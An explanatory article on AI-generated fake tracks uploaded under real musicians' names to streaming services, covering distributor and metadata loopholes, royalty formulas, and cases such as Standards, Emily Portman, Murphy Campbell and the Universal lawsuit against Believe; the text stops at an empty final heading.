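# AI imitations of musicians on streaming services and the money from accidental streams

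## How a song gets onto a streaming service and how plays are paid

AI imitations of musicians are recordings made with a music generator and uploaded to streaming services under a real performer's name or a similar one. Some carry the performer's exact name and appear on the performer's own profile. Others copy a voice or remake a song the performer made famous. The uploader earns royalties when people play them, including fans who wanted the real performer. An accidental stream is a play by a real person who meant to hear, or believed they were hearing, a different artist.

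According to The Verge, fake tracks, some of them probably AI-generated, have appeared under the names of Drake, Beyoncé, the experimental composer William Basinski and the Australian rock band King Gizzard and the Lizard Wizard. Sony Music has asked streaming services to take down more than 135,000 AI-generated songs impersonating its artists, according to the music company iMusician. Michigan Public (2025) also reported AI songs on the pages of performers who have disbanded or died: Uncle Tupelo, the singer Jeff Tweedy's former band; Sophie, an electro-pop artist who died in 2021; and Blaze Foley, a country singer who died in 1989.

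### From the uploader to the artist page

Musicians cannot add albums to Spotify themselves. They have to go through a distributor, a company that delivers recordings to streaming services for artists and labels and passes royalties back. In Blaze Foley's case, the distributor was SoundOn, which specialises in supplying music to TikTok but also delivers to Spotify, Apple Music, Tidal and YouTube. In RNZ's *How an AI-generated song ended up on a dead artist's Spotify page*, an interviewee says somebody probably went to SoundOn, claimed to be Foley and asked for the song to go out everywhere. The song appeared on Foley's official Spotify page, and the royalties went to the impostor.

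Along with the audio, a distributor sends metadata such as the track's title, artist, songwriter, label and release date. The artist field names the performer and determines which artist page the track appears on, meaning the profile that gathers all the music under one performer's name. Spotify does not edit the metadata itself. According to Spotify's *Fixing problems with music metadata*, the company shows music as the metadata describes it, and the label or distributor has to correct a wrong artist name or credit.

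Many acts share a name, so each Spotify artist page has a unique identifier. *Spotify Artist Profile Protection*, a help page from the distributor EmuBands, describes how its clients supply the identifier. The client searches for an artist name and picks the right Spotify page from the results. If the client leaves the field blank, EmuBands asks Spotify to create a new page. Picking a page does not prove that the client is the artist. In many cases, anyone distributing a song can attach it to an existing page, according to The Playground's *Spotify's Biggest Artist Impersonation Problem*.

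Music can end up on the wrong artist's page in the same way by mistake. This often happens to artists with similar names, on every service and through every distributor, according to *Another artist's release is appearing on my Spotify artist page*, a help page from the distributor AWAL. To prevent it, Spotify's *Music mixed up with another artist* points artists to distributors that can deliver music with a specified artist ID. But an impostor can use the same ID to put a track on the page of the artist being imitated.

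In *Not even Spotify is safe from AI slop*, a November 2024 Verge article, Lopatto called the upload process an honor system. The distributor takes the uploader's word for who they are, and Spotify takes the distributor's word. Glenn McDonald, a former Spotify employee who runs the catalogue site Every Noise at Once, told Lopatto that Spotify should have treated such uploads as the work of new artists and given them separate pages.

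A streaming service may suspect a fake when a band's new album arrives through a distributor or label the band has never used, or sounds nothing like the rest of its catalogue. McDonald built tools at Spotify to catch the second kind of mismatch. But artists do change labels, and a legitimate dance remix of an Ed Sheeran song also sounds nothing like Ed Sheeran. Distributors have less reason to check carefully. They earn a cut of the royalties in a low-margin bulk business, where checking costs money and strict checks also catch honest clients. Andrew Batey, who heads the anti-fraud company Beatdapp, told Lopatto that distributors benefit from fraudulent streams even when they take no part in the fraud.

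For years, artists could use their Spotify accounts to see statistics and to complain, but not to refuse a release. In November, Houghton (2026) reported in *Spotify Opens Artist Profile Protection to All Artists* that any artist can now opt in to notices of new music under their name and take themselves off releases that are not theirs. If the artist does nothing, the release still goes live on schedule, unless they have chosen a stricter setting that holds it until they approve it. Somebody has to switch the tool on, which limits its use for artists who have died.

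### Deliberate plays, accidental streams and bot streams

A deliberate play is one where the listener knows whose music they have chosen and gets it. This includes knowingly playing AI-generated songs. A bot stream is a play by an automated or hijacked account, made only to earn royalties or raise play counts. Batey described intruders who log in to real customers' accounts, play a song of their own three times and leave, hiding the false plays among the customers' real ones.

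Streaming services look for plays generated by bots. Spotify says in its guide to royalties that when it detects artificial streaming, it pays nothing for those plays, leaves them out of public counts and stops them from improving a track's place in recommendations. An accidental stream shows no signs of automation, because a real subscriber pressed play on an ordinary phone during normal listening, and nothing in the play itself reveals the mistake.

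Some plays are hard to classify as bot streams or accidental ones, and stream counts do not separate the two. Fortune (2019) reported that in early 2019 bands with names like Bergenulo Five and Bratte Night turned up in the playlists of Spotify users who had never added them. The BBC counted nearly 60,000 streams for Bergenulo Five alone. These were bot streams if intruders started them, but closer to accidental streams if the account owners let their playlists run and heard music they had not picked.

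Accidental streams happen in several ways, most directly through the artist page. A fan opens a band's page, sees a new album at the top and plays it.

Listeners can also reach imitators' songs by mistake through search. Universal Music Group sued the distributor Believe and its subsidiary TuneCore in November 2024, alleging that Believe had uploaded music by "Kendrik Laamar," "Arriana Gramde," "Jutin Biber" and "Llady Gaga." Lopatto read these names as bait for people who mistype. Uploading songs under a misspelled name doesn't require access to the real artist's page.

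Automatic playlists give listeners songs they haven't searched for. The main one here is Release Radar, Spotify's weekly playlist of new releases, which is based on the artists a listener follows or plays. In June 2020, a single that the indie band TV Girl had not made appeared on the band's Spotify page. Spotify notified the band's 119,000 followers, and the song entered the Release Radar of its more than one million monthly listeners, according to the online magazine Input. The song was generic electronic dance music with a stock photograph for a cover. Worried fans wrote to the band to ask whether this was its new direction.

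Spotify has since tightened its recommendations, withholding more than 50 million tracks in 2026 that it classes as spam or "slop", without necessarily removing them, according to EconoTimes' *Spotify Excludes More Than 50 Million Tracks From Recommendations* (2026). By default it also leaves out what it labels AI Personas, profiles whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. That label fits an invented singer but not a real band with a fake album on its page, and Release Radar is designed to recommend new albums by bands the listener follows.

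The other two routes do not involve the artist page. In one, a track in a playlist that a listener saved long ago can be replaced by a different recording with the same title and artist name, and the listener plays it expecting the original. In the other, the listener hears a soundalike, a new recording that resembles a known artist's voice or style but is not by them. A soundalike can circulate under its own name and still collect plays from people convinced they recognise the singer.

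### What a play pays

Every track has two parts that are owned and paid for separately. The recording is the particular performance the listener hears, and the composition is the underlying words and music. Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue in royalties, with about four-fifths of that going to recordings and one-fifth to compositions. A $10 subscription therefore provides around $5.30 for recordings and $1.30 for compositions.

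The split matters most for an AI cover, which is a new AI-generated recording of an existing song. The songwriter can still claim the composition share, but the much larger recording share goes to whoever delivered the new recording. The singer who made the song famous gets nothing unless they also wrote it.

No major service pays a fixed price per play. Spotify, Apple Music and several others use pro-rata payment, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* explains. The service sets aside a royalty pool, the part of its revenue reserved for rightsholders in a given period, and divides it by each recording's share of all streams:

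payment = pool × own streams ÷ all streams

Suppose a service has two subscribers, Ana and Ben, and each contributes $7 a month to the pool after the service takes its cut. Ana plays ten tracks, all by one folk singer. Ben plays ninety, all by one pop group. The singer has 10 of the 100 streams, so the singer earns 14 × 10 ÷ 100 = $1.40 of the $14 pool. The pop group earns the other $12.60, including $5.60 from Ana, who never played the group.

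User-centric payment divides each subscriber's own fee among the artists that subscriber played:

payment = the sum, over all subscribers, of fee × subscriber's streams of the artist ÷ subscriber's total streams

Under the user-centric method, with the same listening, Ana's $7 goes to the folk singer and Ben's $7 to the pop group. Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero (2023), in *Revenue sharing at music streaming platforms*, compared the two methods mathematically and favored the user-centric one. They argue that pro-rata made sense when services lacked the technology to divide money listener by listener, but that services now have it. They also discuss a 2022 study by Alaei and colleagues, which found that artists whose fans stream heavily earn more under pro-rata, and that a service that depends on such an artist might not be profitable under the user-centric method.

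Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero examine a property they call click-fraud-proofness, which requires that when one user changes their listening, no artist's payment changes by more than that user's subscription. The user-centric formula guarantees this because a bot account can only redirect its own fee. Under pro-rata, an account that streams around the clock also draws on other users' fees. But accidental streams come from genuine listeners with their own fees to divide, so under the user-centric method a mistaken play by someone who listens little, like Ana, would cost the real artist more than it does now.

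Whichever formula applies, Spotify pays the label or distributor that delivered the recording, and that company pays its client under whatever agreement they have. The name on the artist page does not affect who gets paid. A fake Foley song could therefore sit on Foley's page and earn money for an impostor, because SoundOn had delivered the song and the impostor was SoundOn's client. The pool is also a fixed sum, so each paid play of a fake slightly lowers the value of everyone else's plays.

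Bergantiños and Moreno-Ternero note that, by industry convention, a stream counts once a user has played a song for at least 30 seconds. The uploader therefore earns nothing when a fan recognises a fake within a few seconds and skips it.

Since April 2024, Spotify has also required a track to have at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months to share in the recording pool. Its *Track monetization eligibility* still gave that rule in mid-2026. The track needs a minimum number of different listeners too, which Spotify keeps secret to prevent gaming. iMusician describes the stream count as global, rolling and separate for each recording, so every song on an album has to qualify by itself. Payment starts with the month in which a track qualifies and does not cover earlier months. According to Label Worx's *How Spotify Royalty Calculations Work Regarding Minimum Stream Eligibility*, a track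 that passes 1,000 streams in its first month earns on all of that month's plays. Composition royalties have no such threshold.

Spotify argued that tens of millions of tracks were earning an average of three cents a month, money that seldom reached anyone because distributors set minimum withdrawals. In 2024 that minimum was $5.35 at DistroKid, a popular low-cost distributor, and $1 at TuneCore, according to ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*. Spotify also expected the rule to stop people from collecting pennies on enormous numbers of tracks. It probably does make that less profitable, but it does much less against a fake on a popular artist's page, which can reach the artist's listeners from its first day. The false TV Girl single had thousands of streams within two weeks. Accidental streams also come from many different people, so the minimum number of listeners is little obstacle.

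### Before and after music generators

The fake TV Girl single appeared years before Suno and Udio, the two best-known AI song generators, which produce complete songs with vocals from written prompts. The band found similar tracks on the pages of 11 other artists, all uploaded on June 25 or 26, 2020. One of those artists was Her's, a British duo whose members had both died in a car crash the year before. TV Girl traced the fake single to a Barcelona company, La Cupola Music, and Spotify took two weeks to move the track to a separate page.

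Eighteen months earlier, fans had mistaken albums credited to "Queen Carter" and "Sister Solana" on Spotify and Apple Music for surprise releases by Beyoncé and the R&B singer SZA. The albums were stolen demos and old tracks that someone had uploaded through the distributor Soundrop, Hypebot (2019) reported. The Beyoncé albums stayed up for about a day, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Why fake Beyoncé albums on Spotify and Apple Music*.

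Each of those schemes needed a recording. Fraudsters used to digitise obscure old albums or slightly alter existing songs, Batey told Lopatto, and AI has reduced that work. A novice can now make a professional-sounding song in seconds, Fortune (2026) reported. The law firm Venable also says in *Fraud and the Collapse of Scarcity* (2026) that AI has made music cheaper to produce, but adds that home recording and cheap distribution had already produced too much music before AI generators arrived. By spring 2026, about 44% of the tracks reaching the French service Deezer each day were AI-generated.

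Generators also widened the range of music that could be faked. In 2020 nobody could cheaply order a song that sounded like TV Girl, so the band's fans heard the difference at once. In March 2026 SZA, whose own demos had gone out under the name Sister Solana, complained of hearing AI covers of Olivia Dean, a singer who had only just broken through. SZA said Dean "can't even collect the streams."

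## Fake albums on the pages of HEALTH, Swans and Standards, 2024

In the autumn of 2024, a new album credited to the band HEALTH appeared in Verge reporter Lopatto's Release Radar. The cover did not look like HEALTH's work, and the music was not theirs. It was one of three fake albums that appeared on the band's Spotify page that weekend. A week later, Lopatto saw a new album credited to the Norwegian pop singer Annie. It was more believable because Annie had just released a single, "The Sky Is Blue." Lopatto could not find the single in the track list, played the album anyway, and heard birdsong and a vaguely New Age instrumental.

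When she complained to friends, one replied that he often got such albums in his own Release Radar. That autumn they also appeared on the pages of the experimental rock band Swans, the progressive rock bands Asia and Gong, and the guitar band Standards. The albums had the artists' names but sounded nothing like their music. Some disappeared within days, while others stayed up even when the artist objected. Spotify did not yet offer artists its approval tool. Fakes have since appeared on jazz musicians' pages too.

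### Earlier fakes: Swiss rock and metalcore

The method was already in use before that autumn. Around the start of 2024, AI-generated albums appeared on the pages of three Swiss rock bands, Bell Baronets, Basement Saints and Mama Jefferson, according to Negative White's *More AI-generated Fake Albums On Spotify Discovered*. Mama Jefferson was on a break at the time because its singer had left the country.

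In late August somebody did the same to bands in metalcore, a mix of heavy metal and hardcore punk. MetalSucks' *A.I. Generated Metalcore is Flooding Spotify and Targeting Some Major Bands* put the number of bands at about 20, while Louder's *Spotify are hosting fake songs by at least 30 major metal bands* (2024) put it at 30 or more. The bands included Caliban, Alpha Wolf, Fit for an Autopsy and Bury Tomorrow. The songs had similar black-and-white artwork that looked AI-generated, which suggests one person or group was behind them. Alpha Wolf announced that "metalcore has been hacked," but the uploader did not need to break into anyone's account. Caliban told fans the song on its profile had come through "a dubious distributor."

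Idioteq's *AI-Generated Metalcore Floods Spotify* traced the songs to a company called Vibratech Musicians and described them as instrumentals made to mimic well-known metalcore bands. Because these fakes were in the right genre, a Caliban fan might take one for a new instrumental and keep listening, while someone who heard birdsong on Annie's page would know almost at once that it wasn't hers. A play has to last 30 seconds to count, so the metalcore fakes probably earned more per listener. MetalSucks pointed out that such a track also keeps collecting plays while the band waits for its removal.

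### Why one-word names suit the method

The company that delivered the one-word fakes did not answer Lopatto's request for comment, so the reason for choosing such names can only be inferred. They probably help a fake look like an honest mistake. Standards, Asia and Gong are ordinary words that several acts might pick, and most albums on the wrong page really are mistakes. Riley Rogers, who sings and plays guitar in the Texas blues rock trio The Infamists, once found an unfamiliar album called *Death Note* on the band's page. According to Dallas Observer's *Denton Band Triumphs Over AI Scam*, Rogers first assumed that another band with the same name had uploaded it by accident, but the overproduced sound and ChatGPT-like lyrics changed Rogers's mind.

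Standards also has a harder time claiming its name because it is a common word. In 2020 Spotify told TV Girl, a band with a more distinctive name, that it could not take down somebody else's music without "just cause." Input reported that anyone could apparently release a TV Girl song because the band held no copyright in its name.

Short names also make mass production easier. Gupta Music, the label on the fake Standards album, credited most of its releases to one-word acts such as "Rany," "Living," "Bedroom" and "Culture," and gave each album the same name as its supposed band. A label that uses common words as band names will sometimes pick the name of a real group, so some of the albums may have landed on real artists' pages by chance. Lopatto, however, concluded that somebody had targeted the well-known artists directly, and the appearance of three albums on HEALTH's page in one weekend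 is hard to explain as coincidence.

Once an album is on a real band's page, Spotify brings it to the fans. When Spotify launched the Release Radar playlist, it promised in *Say Hello to Release Radar* (2016) that an artist's new releases would automatically go into every follower's playlist. *Getting music on Release Radar*, also from Spotify, explains that an artist can pitch a particular song, but that Spotify chooses from the release if nobody does, so an impostor does not have to pitch one. Spotify can keep a song in the playlist for up to four weeks if the listener has not heard it yet.

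Each listener gets only one song per artist per week, so a fake can take the place of a real new song. This is a particular risk for someone like Annie, whose own single had just come out.

### Six weeks on the Standards page

The fake Standards album appeared on 26 September 2024 on the band's Spotify page, which had a blue verification mark. Marcos Mena, the band's lead songwriter and guitarist, expected Spotify to take care of it and emailed the company. On 8 October Spotify replied that the content was "mapped correctly to the artist's page" and told him to contact his music provider for more help. On 8 November the album was still there, listed first in the band's discography. It was gone by 11 November.

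Spotify's answer was correct only in that somebody had named Standards as the artist in the metadata, which put the album on the Standards page. Spotify did not address whether Standards had made the album. Its advice was of little use, because Mena's provider had not delivered the album, and correcting the metadata was up to the people who had put it on the wrong page.

Mena asked his own distributor to get the album taken down. He learned it was gone only when Lopatto wrote to ask whether he had been involved. She was already reporting the story when the album disappeared, and her questions may have sped up its removal.

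It is unknown how many people played the album or whether it earned anything. Mena mainly objected that the fake was detracting from a real album Standards had released that year. Lopatto imagined a person who sees Standards open for another band, looks them up on Spotify afterwards and gets the fake. A longtime fan would probably spot the problem, but a newcomer who has heard only one set might lose interest without the band ever knowing.

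### Gupta Music and Ameritz

The real band Standards releases its music through Topshelf Records. Lopatto looked up the label Gupta Music on Every Noise at Once, McDonald's catalogue site, and found more than 700 releases with very similar covers that looked AI-made. A search for the label's name turned up only a TED talk from 14 years earlier by a man named Robert Gupta. Gupta Media, a well-known marketing agency that works for Sony Music and Disney Music Group, told her it had no connection to the label.

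Spotify confirmed to Lopatto that the fakes had all come from a licensor called Ameritz Music. Ameritz supplied the Standards album, which carried the name Gupta Music, so there were at least two businesses between the uploader and Spotify. Any royalties would have gone back through them, with nothing for Standards or Topshelf. Lopatto did not identify the people behind Gupta Music, and it is not clear whether Ameritz knew that the albums were fake.

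Spotify ended its relationship with Ameritz and removed the music. Chris Macowski, Spotify's global head of music communication, cited "significant and repeated violations" of the company's Metadata Style Guide. Spotify could also have cited its ban on impersonation. According to The Week's *Spotify has an issue with 'fake artists'*, the company said it allowed music made with AI tools as long as the music did not break its other policies, including that ban. A metadata violation is probably easier to establish, since Spotify only needs to show that the artist's name was wrong, without working out who made the music or what they intended.

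Losing Spotify was a serious penalty for Ameritz, but it cut off only one source of fake albums. Batey, the head of Beatdapp, told Lopatto that sophisticated operations use several fake labels and several distributors so that no single closure puts them out of business. Lopatto found three more labels uploading in bulk: Future Jazz Records, Ancient Lake Records and Beat Street Music. Each had hundreds of albums with covers that looked AI-generated, and most of the albums had disappeared by the time she published.

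She could not tell how these labels meant to attract listeners. An invented act with no fans is unlikely to reach Spotify's minimum of 1,000 streams a year by accident, so its owner would have to use bots or get it onto popular playlists.

### What Spotify could have checked

The warning signs that McDonald described to Lopatto were largely present in the Standards case. The label had changed from Topshelf to Gupta Music, Ameritz does not seem to have been the band's usual distributor, and Mena said that anyone with ears could hear it was not his band. Each sign can be innocent on its own, but few established bands change their label, distributor and whole style on the same day. Spotify could probably have held such releases for human review without delaying many honest ones.

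Checking the sound would have been less reliable in August, when the fakes imitated metalcore, but checking the label or distributor would have worked just as well, since that does not depend on how good the imitation is.

On a new page of its own, as McDonald wanted, the fake Standards album would have had no followers for Release Radar to reach, but it could still have come up in searches. The fake Bell Baronets and Basement Saints albums did end up on separate pages under the same names, and Negative White reported that this hurt Basement Saints' search results.

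McDonald also thought it "fairly crazy" that Spotify validated music without input from the artist. In September 2025 Spotify said it was testing new ways for leading distributors to stop such deliveries at the source, and would put more resources into its process for handling mismatched content.

### What a distributor stands to lose

Stopping fakes at the source depends on distributors, who have little incentive to do it. Checking for fakes costs them money, and they take a cut of any royalties. Negative White argued that fakes of little-known bands are also unlikely to bring distributors bad publicity or a lawsuit.

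Some distributors take no cut of royalties. TuneCore's basic service charges users a fee and passes on all their royalties, according to Complete Music Update's *Universal Music claims Believe has built its business on “industrial-scale copyright infringement”* (2024). Under that model, the distributor earns the same from a fake however many streams it gets, but it also has very little money to spend on checking each client. Negative White quoted a New York Times report that put the price of an annual subscription at $20. A few minutes of a reviewer's time could use up much of that.

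The pressure on distributors to be careful comes mostly from the streaming services. McDonald noted that distributors get into trouble with the services if they let through too many junk acts, as Ameritz did. Spotify also gives "Preferred" status to distributors that meet its highest standards on metadata and infringement. According to Hypebot's *UMG sues Tunecore and Believe* (2024), 14 companies had that status as artist distributors, including DistroKid and CD Baby but not TuneCore. TuneCore's parent, the French company Believe, had it only as a distributor for labels.

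Charley Kiefer, who heads digital strategy at the distribution arm of the label Secretly Canadian, told Michigan Public in 2025 that the problem was likely to grow unless both "plug and play distributors" and the streaming services acted.

### Misspelled names and Universal's lawsuit

Universal's lawsuit against Believe and TuneCore concerned a different way of catching listeners, with uploads under misspelled names. Universal filed it on 4 November 2024 together with two other music companies, ABKCO and Concord, and asked for at least $500 million. These are some of the tracks listed in UMG Recordings' *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2024):

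| Real artist and song | Name on the upload | Title on the upload |
|---|---|---|
| Kali Uchis, "Moonlight" | Kall Uchis | Moonlight Remix |
| Ariana Grande, "34+35" | Arriana Gramde | 34 +35 (Remix) |
| Rihanna, "S&M" | Rihamna | S&M - Remix |
| Billie Eilish, "bellyache" | Libra | bellyache - speed |
| Lady Gaga, "Just Dance" | Llady gaga | Just Dance (sped up) |

According to the plaintiffs, these tracks were altered copies of the real recordings, and many were just sped up. A person who plays "Just Dance (sped up)" hears Lady Gaga's own voice, so the track is not an AI imitation. The stream is only partly accidental, since the listener may be mistaken about who released the track. The recording money goes to the uploader's side when it should go to the company that owns the original.

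The complaint doesn't include Lopatto's suggestion that the misspellings catch people who mistype a name. Complete Music Update described them as a way to avoid detection, since a filter that looks for "Ariana Grande" may miss "Arriana Gramde." That seems the better explanation, because "Arriana Gramde," "Kendrik Laamar" and "Jutin Biber" have two mistakes each, and few people would type exactly those. But a search that tolerates small errors could still show the fakes to someone who spelled the name correctly, and Complete Music Update also mentioned fraudsters who upload famous tracks hoping that people searching for the real version will play theirs. Of the nine examples in the complaint's main list, five had names that looked nothing like the singer's, such as "Libra," so listeners presumably found those by song title.

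UMG Recordings accused Believe of knowingly building its business on such uploads. It said Believe already compared the metadata of incoming tracks with that of trending songs and used audio fingerprinting, which identifies a recording from its sound, but let obvious copies through. It also alleged Believe claimed ownership of some of the recordings through YouTube's Content ID system, dropped the claims when the real owners objected, and kept distributing the same tracks to Spotify and other services.

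As for motive, the complaint stated that most of Believe's revenue comes from keeping a share of what the services pay, so more streams mean more money. That does not fit TuneCore's basic service, if its users keep all their royalties. Yet Complete Music Update thought TuneCore was obviously how Believe signed up anybody who asked. It also rejected the idea that Believe had set out to attract fraudsters, and noted that the company was a founding member of the Music Fights Fraud Alliance.

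Hypebot suggested that Universal may also have singled out Believe because Believe had spoken against a royalty reform that Universal supported. Believe had called the plan a "reverse Robin Hood" system that took from rising artists to pay established ones.

Believe responded the day after the filing in a statement printed in Music Business Worldwide's *Believe and TuneCore say they ‘strongly refute’ copyright infringement claims*. It said it would fight the claims and had "robust tools and processes" for what it called an industrywide challenge. It also said music stores had given it top-tier and preferred status, though TuneCore itself did not have that status, at least on Spotify.

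Lopatto had thought the case might change how distributors filter uploads, because they would check more if lawsuits cost them more than moderation. In late December 2025 the two sides asked the court to pause the case for settlement talks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Universal Music Ends Copyright Suit Against French Label Believe* (2026). On 3 April 2026, before any judgment, they agreed to dismiss all the claims permanently on undisclosed financial terms, as Music Business Worldwide's *UMG and Believe settle lawsuit that alleged ‘industrial-scale’ copyright infringement* reported. Believe said only that the parties had settled amicably. HotNewHipHop noted that it is not known whether Believe paid Universal or changed its policies. Believe had also settled an earlier suit, which Round Hill Music brought in 2020 over compositions Round Hill controlled.

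In the week of the settlement, SoundOn, which distributed the fake Blaze Foley song, announced that it would use ACRCloud's technology to catch manipulated audio before it reaches streaming services. That should help catch a sped-up Lady Gaga recording, because there is an original to compare it with. But a newly generated album like the ones on Annie's and Standards' pages would probably pass, since it copies no existing recording and only the name on it is false.

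## Folk musicians copied onto their own pages: Emily Portman and Murphy Campbell

In July 2025, an album called "Orca" appeared on the British folk singer Emily Portman's pages. She learned of it when a fan congratulated her on her new album. AFP's *Easiest scam in the world* (2025) reports that she had not released an album since 2022, but "Orca" was listed under her name on Spotify, Apple Music and numerous other services. It was harder to dismiss than the albums that appeared on the pages of Standards and Annie in 2024, which anyone who knew those artists could hear were somebody else's.

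The fan wrote that "English folk is in good hands," according to MusicRadar's *I'll never be able to sing that perfectly in tune*. The fan had evidently enjoyed the album and believed Portman was singing. Two of its tracks, "Sprig of Thyme" and "Silent Hearth," had titles similar to those of Portman's own songs, and the instruments and lyrics also imitated hers.

Portman soon recognised the music as AI. She found the lyrics "vacuous" and the vocals too clean. "I'll never be able to sing that perfectly in tune," she told the BBC. She said other people were fooled, though the number of plays is unknown. In an Ipsos study for Deezer that November, almost all listeners failed to tell AI-generated tracks from human ones. Portman's fans knew her voice, but someone who opens a singer's own page has little reason to check who is singing.

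Other fakes were much cruder. Fans of the New York songwriter Josh Kaufman wrote to him about his change of style after the song "Someone Who's Love Me" appeared on his page. Kaufman compared it to "a Casio keyboard demo with broken English lyrics." Father John Misty, Iron and Wine and Jeff Tweedy also had to get fakes taken down, and MusicRadar suggested that the uploaders were targeting folk and Americana performers. The 2024 fakes appeared on the pages of rock and metalcore bands, so folk is probably not the only target.

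Portman told the BBC that some services removed "Orca" quickly, but Spotify took three weeks. AFP reported that services took between 24 hours and eight weeks to act on requests by Portman and the Australian musician Paul Bender. The eight-week figure is probably Bender's, since he said he waited more than eight weeks. It is unclear which service acted within a day.

### Spotify's same-name explanation

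Spotify said the albums had gone to "the wrong profile of a different artist by the same name." Honest mix-ups like this are common, but this explanation would require a second Emily Portman who also sang folk and chose similar titles.

Bender got much the same answer. He plays bass in the Grammy-nominated band Hiatus Kaiyote and has a side project, The Sweet Enoughs, with more than 30 million streams. In early 2025 a song he had not made appeared on the project's page. Sainsbury (2025), in *“Shut the door Spotify”. Artists hit by AI rip-offs on streaming platforms*, reported that two more appeared while Bender and his manager, Si Gould, were still pursuing the matter. Spotify's app for artists then notified Bender that further singles were scheduled, but he had no way to refuse them.

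Spotify blamed a "mapping" problem, an explanation Bender called "laughable." He says the streaming services also insisted that the songs were not AI. The four fakes were eventually moved from his page to four new profiles, each called The Sweet Enoughs. Glenn McDonald, the former Spotify employee, had recommended roughly this for such uploads, but it leaves the impostor's songs available under the band's name.

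### Murphy Campbell's songs on Spotify

Murphy Campbell, a folk singer from North Carolina, performs traditional Appalachian songs. She found several songs on her Spotify page that she had recorded but never uploaded there, and the vocals sounded off. Music Business Worldwide's *A folk musician had her voice cloned by AI* (2026) dates the discovery to January 2026. Rolling Stone covered the fakes on 25 March 2026 and The Verge on 4 April.

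O'Brien (2026), in *A folk musician became a target for AI fakes*, ran one of the songs, "Four Marys," through two AI detectors, and both rated it as probably AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but these results matched Campbell's own judgment. She concluded that somebody had taken her performances from YouTube, made AI covers of them and uploaded the covers under her name. She cannot prove this, but YouTube was where the songs could be heard.

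The British songwriter Benedict Cork had a similar experience a few weeks later, though the copy did not appear on his own page. *AI Slop Is Flooding Streaming—and Musicians Are Fighting Back* (Chow, 2026) reports that Cork posted a clip of an unfinished song, "Something Kinda Strange," which passed 100,000 plays on TikTok. Within days a complete version, with a full band, a new second verse and a bridge, was on streaming services under the name Eduardo Arguelles. Cork admitted that he wished he had written some of the new lyrics. He got the song removed after a few days.

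Campbell had to ask repeatedly before the services acted. "I became a pest," she told O'Brien. By April the fakes seemed to be gone from Apple Music and YouTube Music, but at least one was still on Spotify, under a second profile called Murphy Campbell.

### Copyright claims against Campbell's own videos

On 25 March, the day Rolling Stone's article came out, someone using the name Murphy Rider uploaded a series of videos to YouTube through Vydia, a music distributor. The videos never became public, but the uploader used them to claim ownership of the music in several of Campbell's videos. YouTube told Campbell that she was "sharing revenues with the copyright owners of the music detected in your video," which was her performance of the traditional song "Darling Corey."

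The claims went through Content ID, YouTube's automated matching system. A company with access supplies a reference file, a recording it says it owns or represents. The system compares other people's videos with that file and places a claim on those that match. A claimed video usually stays up, but the claimant can take its advertising money. If the uploader does not object within five days, the money goes to the claimant, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026).

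A match shows that two recordings are the same, but not who made them, so whoever registers first has an advantage. Major labels routinely register their catalogues, so a thief who submitted a Rihanna single would probably run into an existing entry. A folk singer who has only posted videos may have no entry. If someone copies her performance and registers it, the software treats that person as the owner and her original video as a match for their music.

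Roy LaManna, Vydia's founder, thinks this is what happened to Campbell. He wrote that people had probably noticed she was missing from the databases of audio fingerprints and "exploited the system to file the song first." He also denied that AI had any part in the claims, saying that a claim needs an exact match and an AI cover would not produce one. LaManna was defending his company, but if he is right about exact matching, Murphy Rider's videos must have contained Campbell's real recordings. Apparently nobody except the uploader has seen the videos.

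Vydia released the claims and banned the user. LaManna said that 0.02% of the more than six million claims Vydia had filed through Content ID were invalid, a rate he called "amazing" by industry standards. That is about 1,200 claims, not counting false claims that nobody contested. A musician who earns a few dollars a month from a video may well not bother to contest one.

### Why traditional songs are exposed

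"In the Pines," another of the songs in the claims, dates back to at least the 1870s. Like the rest, it is in the public domain, so nobody owns its words and music and anyone may record it, but Campbell owns her recordings. The claims could have been valid only if Murphy Rider had made the recordings in Campbell's videos.

Traditional songs are probably easier to exploit because nobody owns them. The songwriter of a recent hit can claim the composition share from an AI cover and so has a reason to look for unlicensed copies, but a traditional ballad has no songwriter or publisher to do this. It may also exist in hundreds of legitimate versions. Lead Belly and Nirvana both recorded "In the Pines," for example. Another "Four Marys" on a folk singer's page looks ordinary to listeners and to anyone checking uploads.

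Disputes over such songs also get confusing because a claimant can switch between claiming rights to the recording, the tune and somebody's arrangement of the tune, as happened to Samantha Shokin in the autumn of 2026.

### Samantha Shokin and "Bre Petrunko"

Gault (2026), in *How an AI Content Mill Put a Real Musician Through Copyright Hell*, reported that Shokin, a writer and musician, recorded 50 seconds of the Bulgarian folk song "Bre Petrunko" during the pandemic and later posted it on YouTube, where it drew 125,000 views. The video disappeared in October 2026 after a company called Media Nov Records claimed it, though nobody had made an AI imitation of Shokin.

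Media Nov told Gault's publication, 404 Media, that it ran 500 YouTube channels. The channels 404 Media examined were full of repetitive electronic music with AI-generated pictures. Media Nov's website dates the company to 1996, but the Irish company register shows it incorporated in October 2025.

Media Nov had sent YouTube a removal request, which is harsher than a Content ID claim because the video comes down and the channel gets a strike. The uploader can file a counter-notification, and under US law the video then returns unless the claimant shows within ten business days that it has sued. But that period starts only if YouTube accepts the counter-notification, and YouTube rejected both of Shokin's. It told her to take the matter up with the copyright holder, in practice Media Nov, which was not answering her.

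Media Nov replied when 404 Media contacted it. According to TechSpot's *AI music company claims copyright over musician's own recording* (2026), Media Nov asked Shokin to prove ownership and mentioned Philip Koutev, a composer who popularised an arrangement of the song in 1963. Minutes later it withdrew the request, saying the video had "not generated revenue or received views." YouTube restored the video about a day later. Media Nov said it still intended to take legal action, but never named the work in its catalogue that had triggered the claim.

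One possible explanation is a sample pack, a collection of short recordings that producers buy to use in their own tracks. The company Loopmasters had sold Shokin's recording in such a pack without her knowledge, and later apologised and agreed to pay her royalties. By then dozens of dance tracks contained her voice. If Media Nov handles one of them, its software could have found the same voice in both recordings and treated the older one as the copy.

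YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests that came through its public web form in 2025 to be likely false claims of ownership, according to Novaknown. Uploaders contested 9.9% of removals made through the form, in about 267,000 counter-notifications, which implies about 2.7 million removals. Alfred Steiner, a copyright lawyer, told 404 Media that many platforms put a video back once the uploader asserts a right to it, because doing so carries no risk for the platform.

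### Inactive and dead artists

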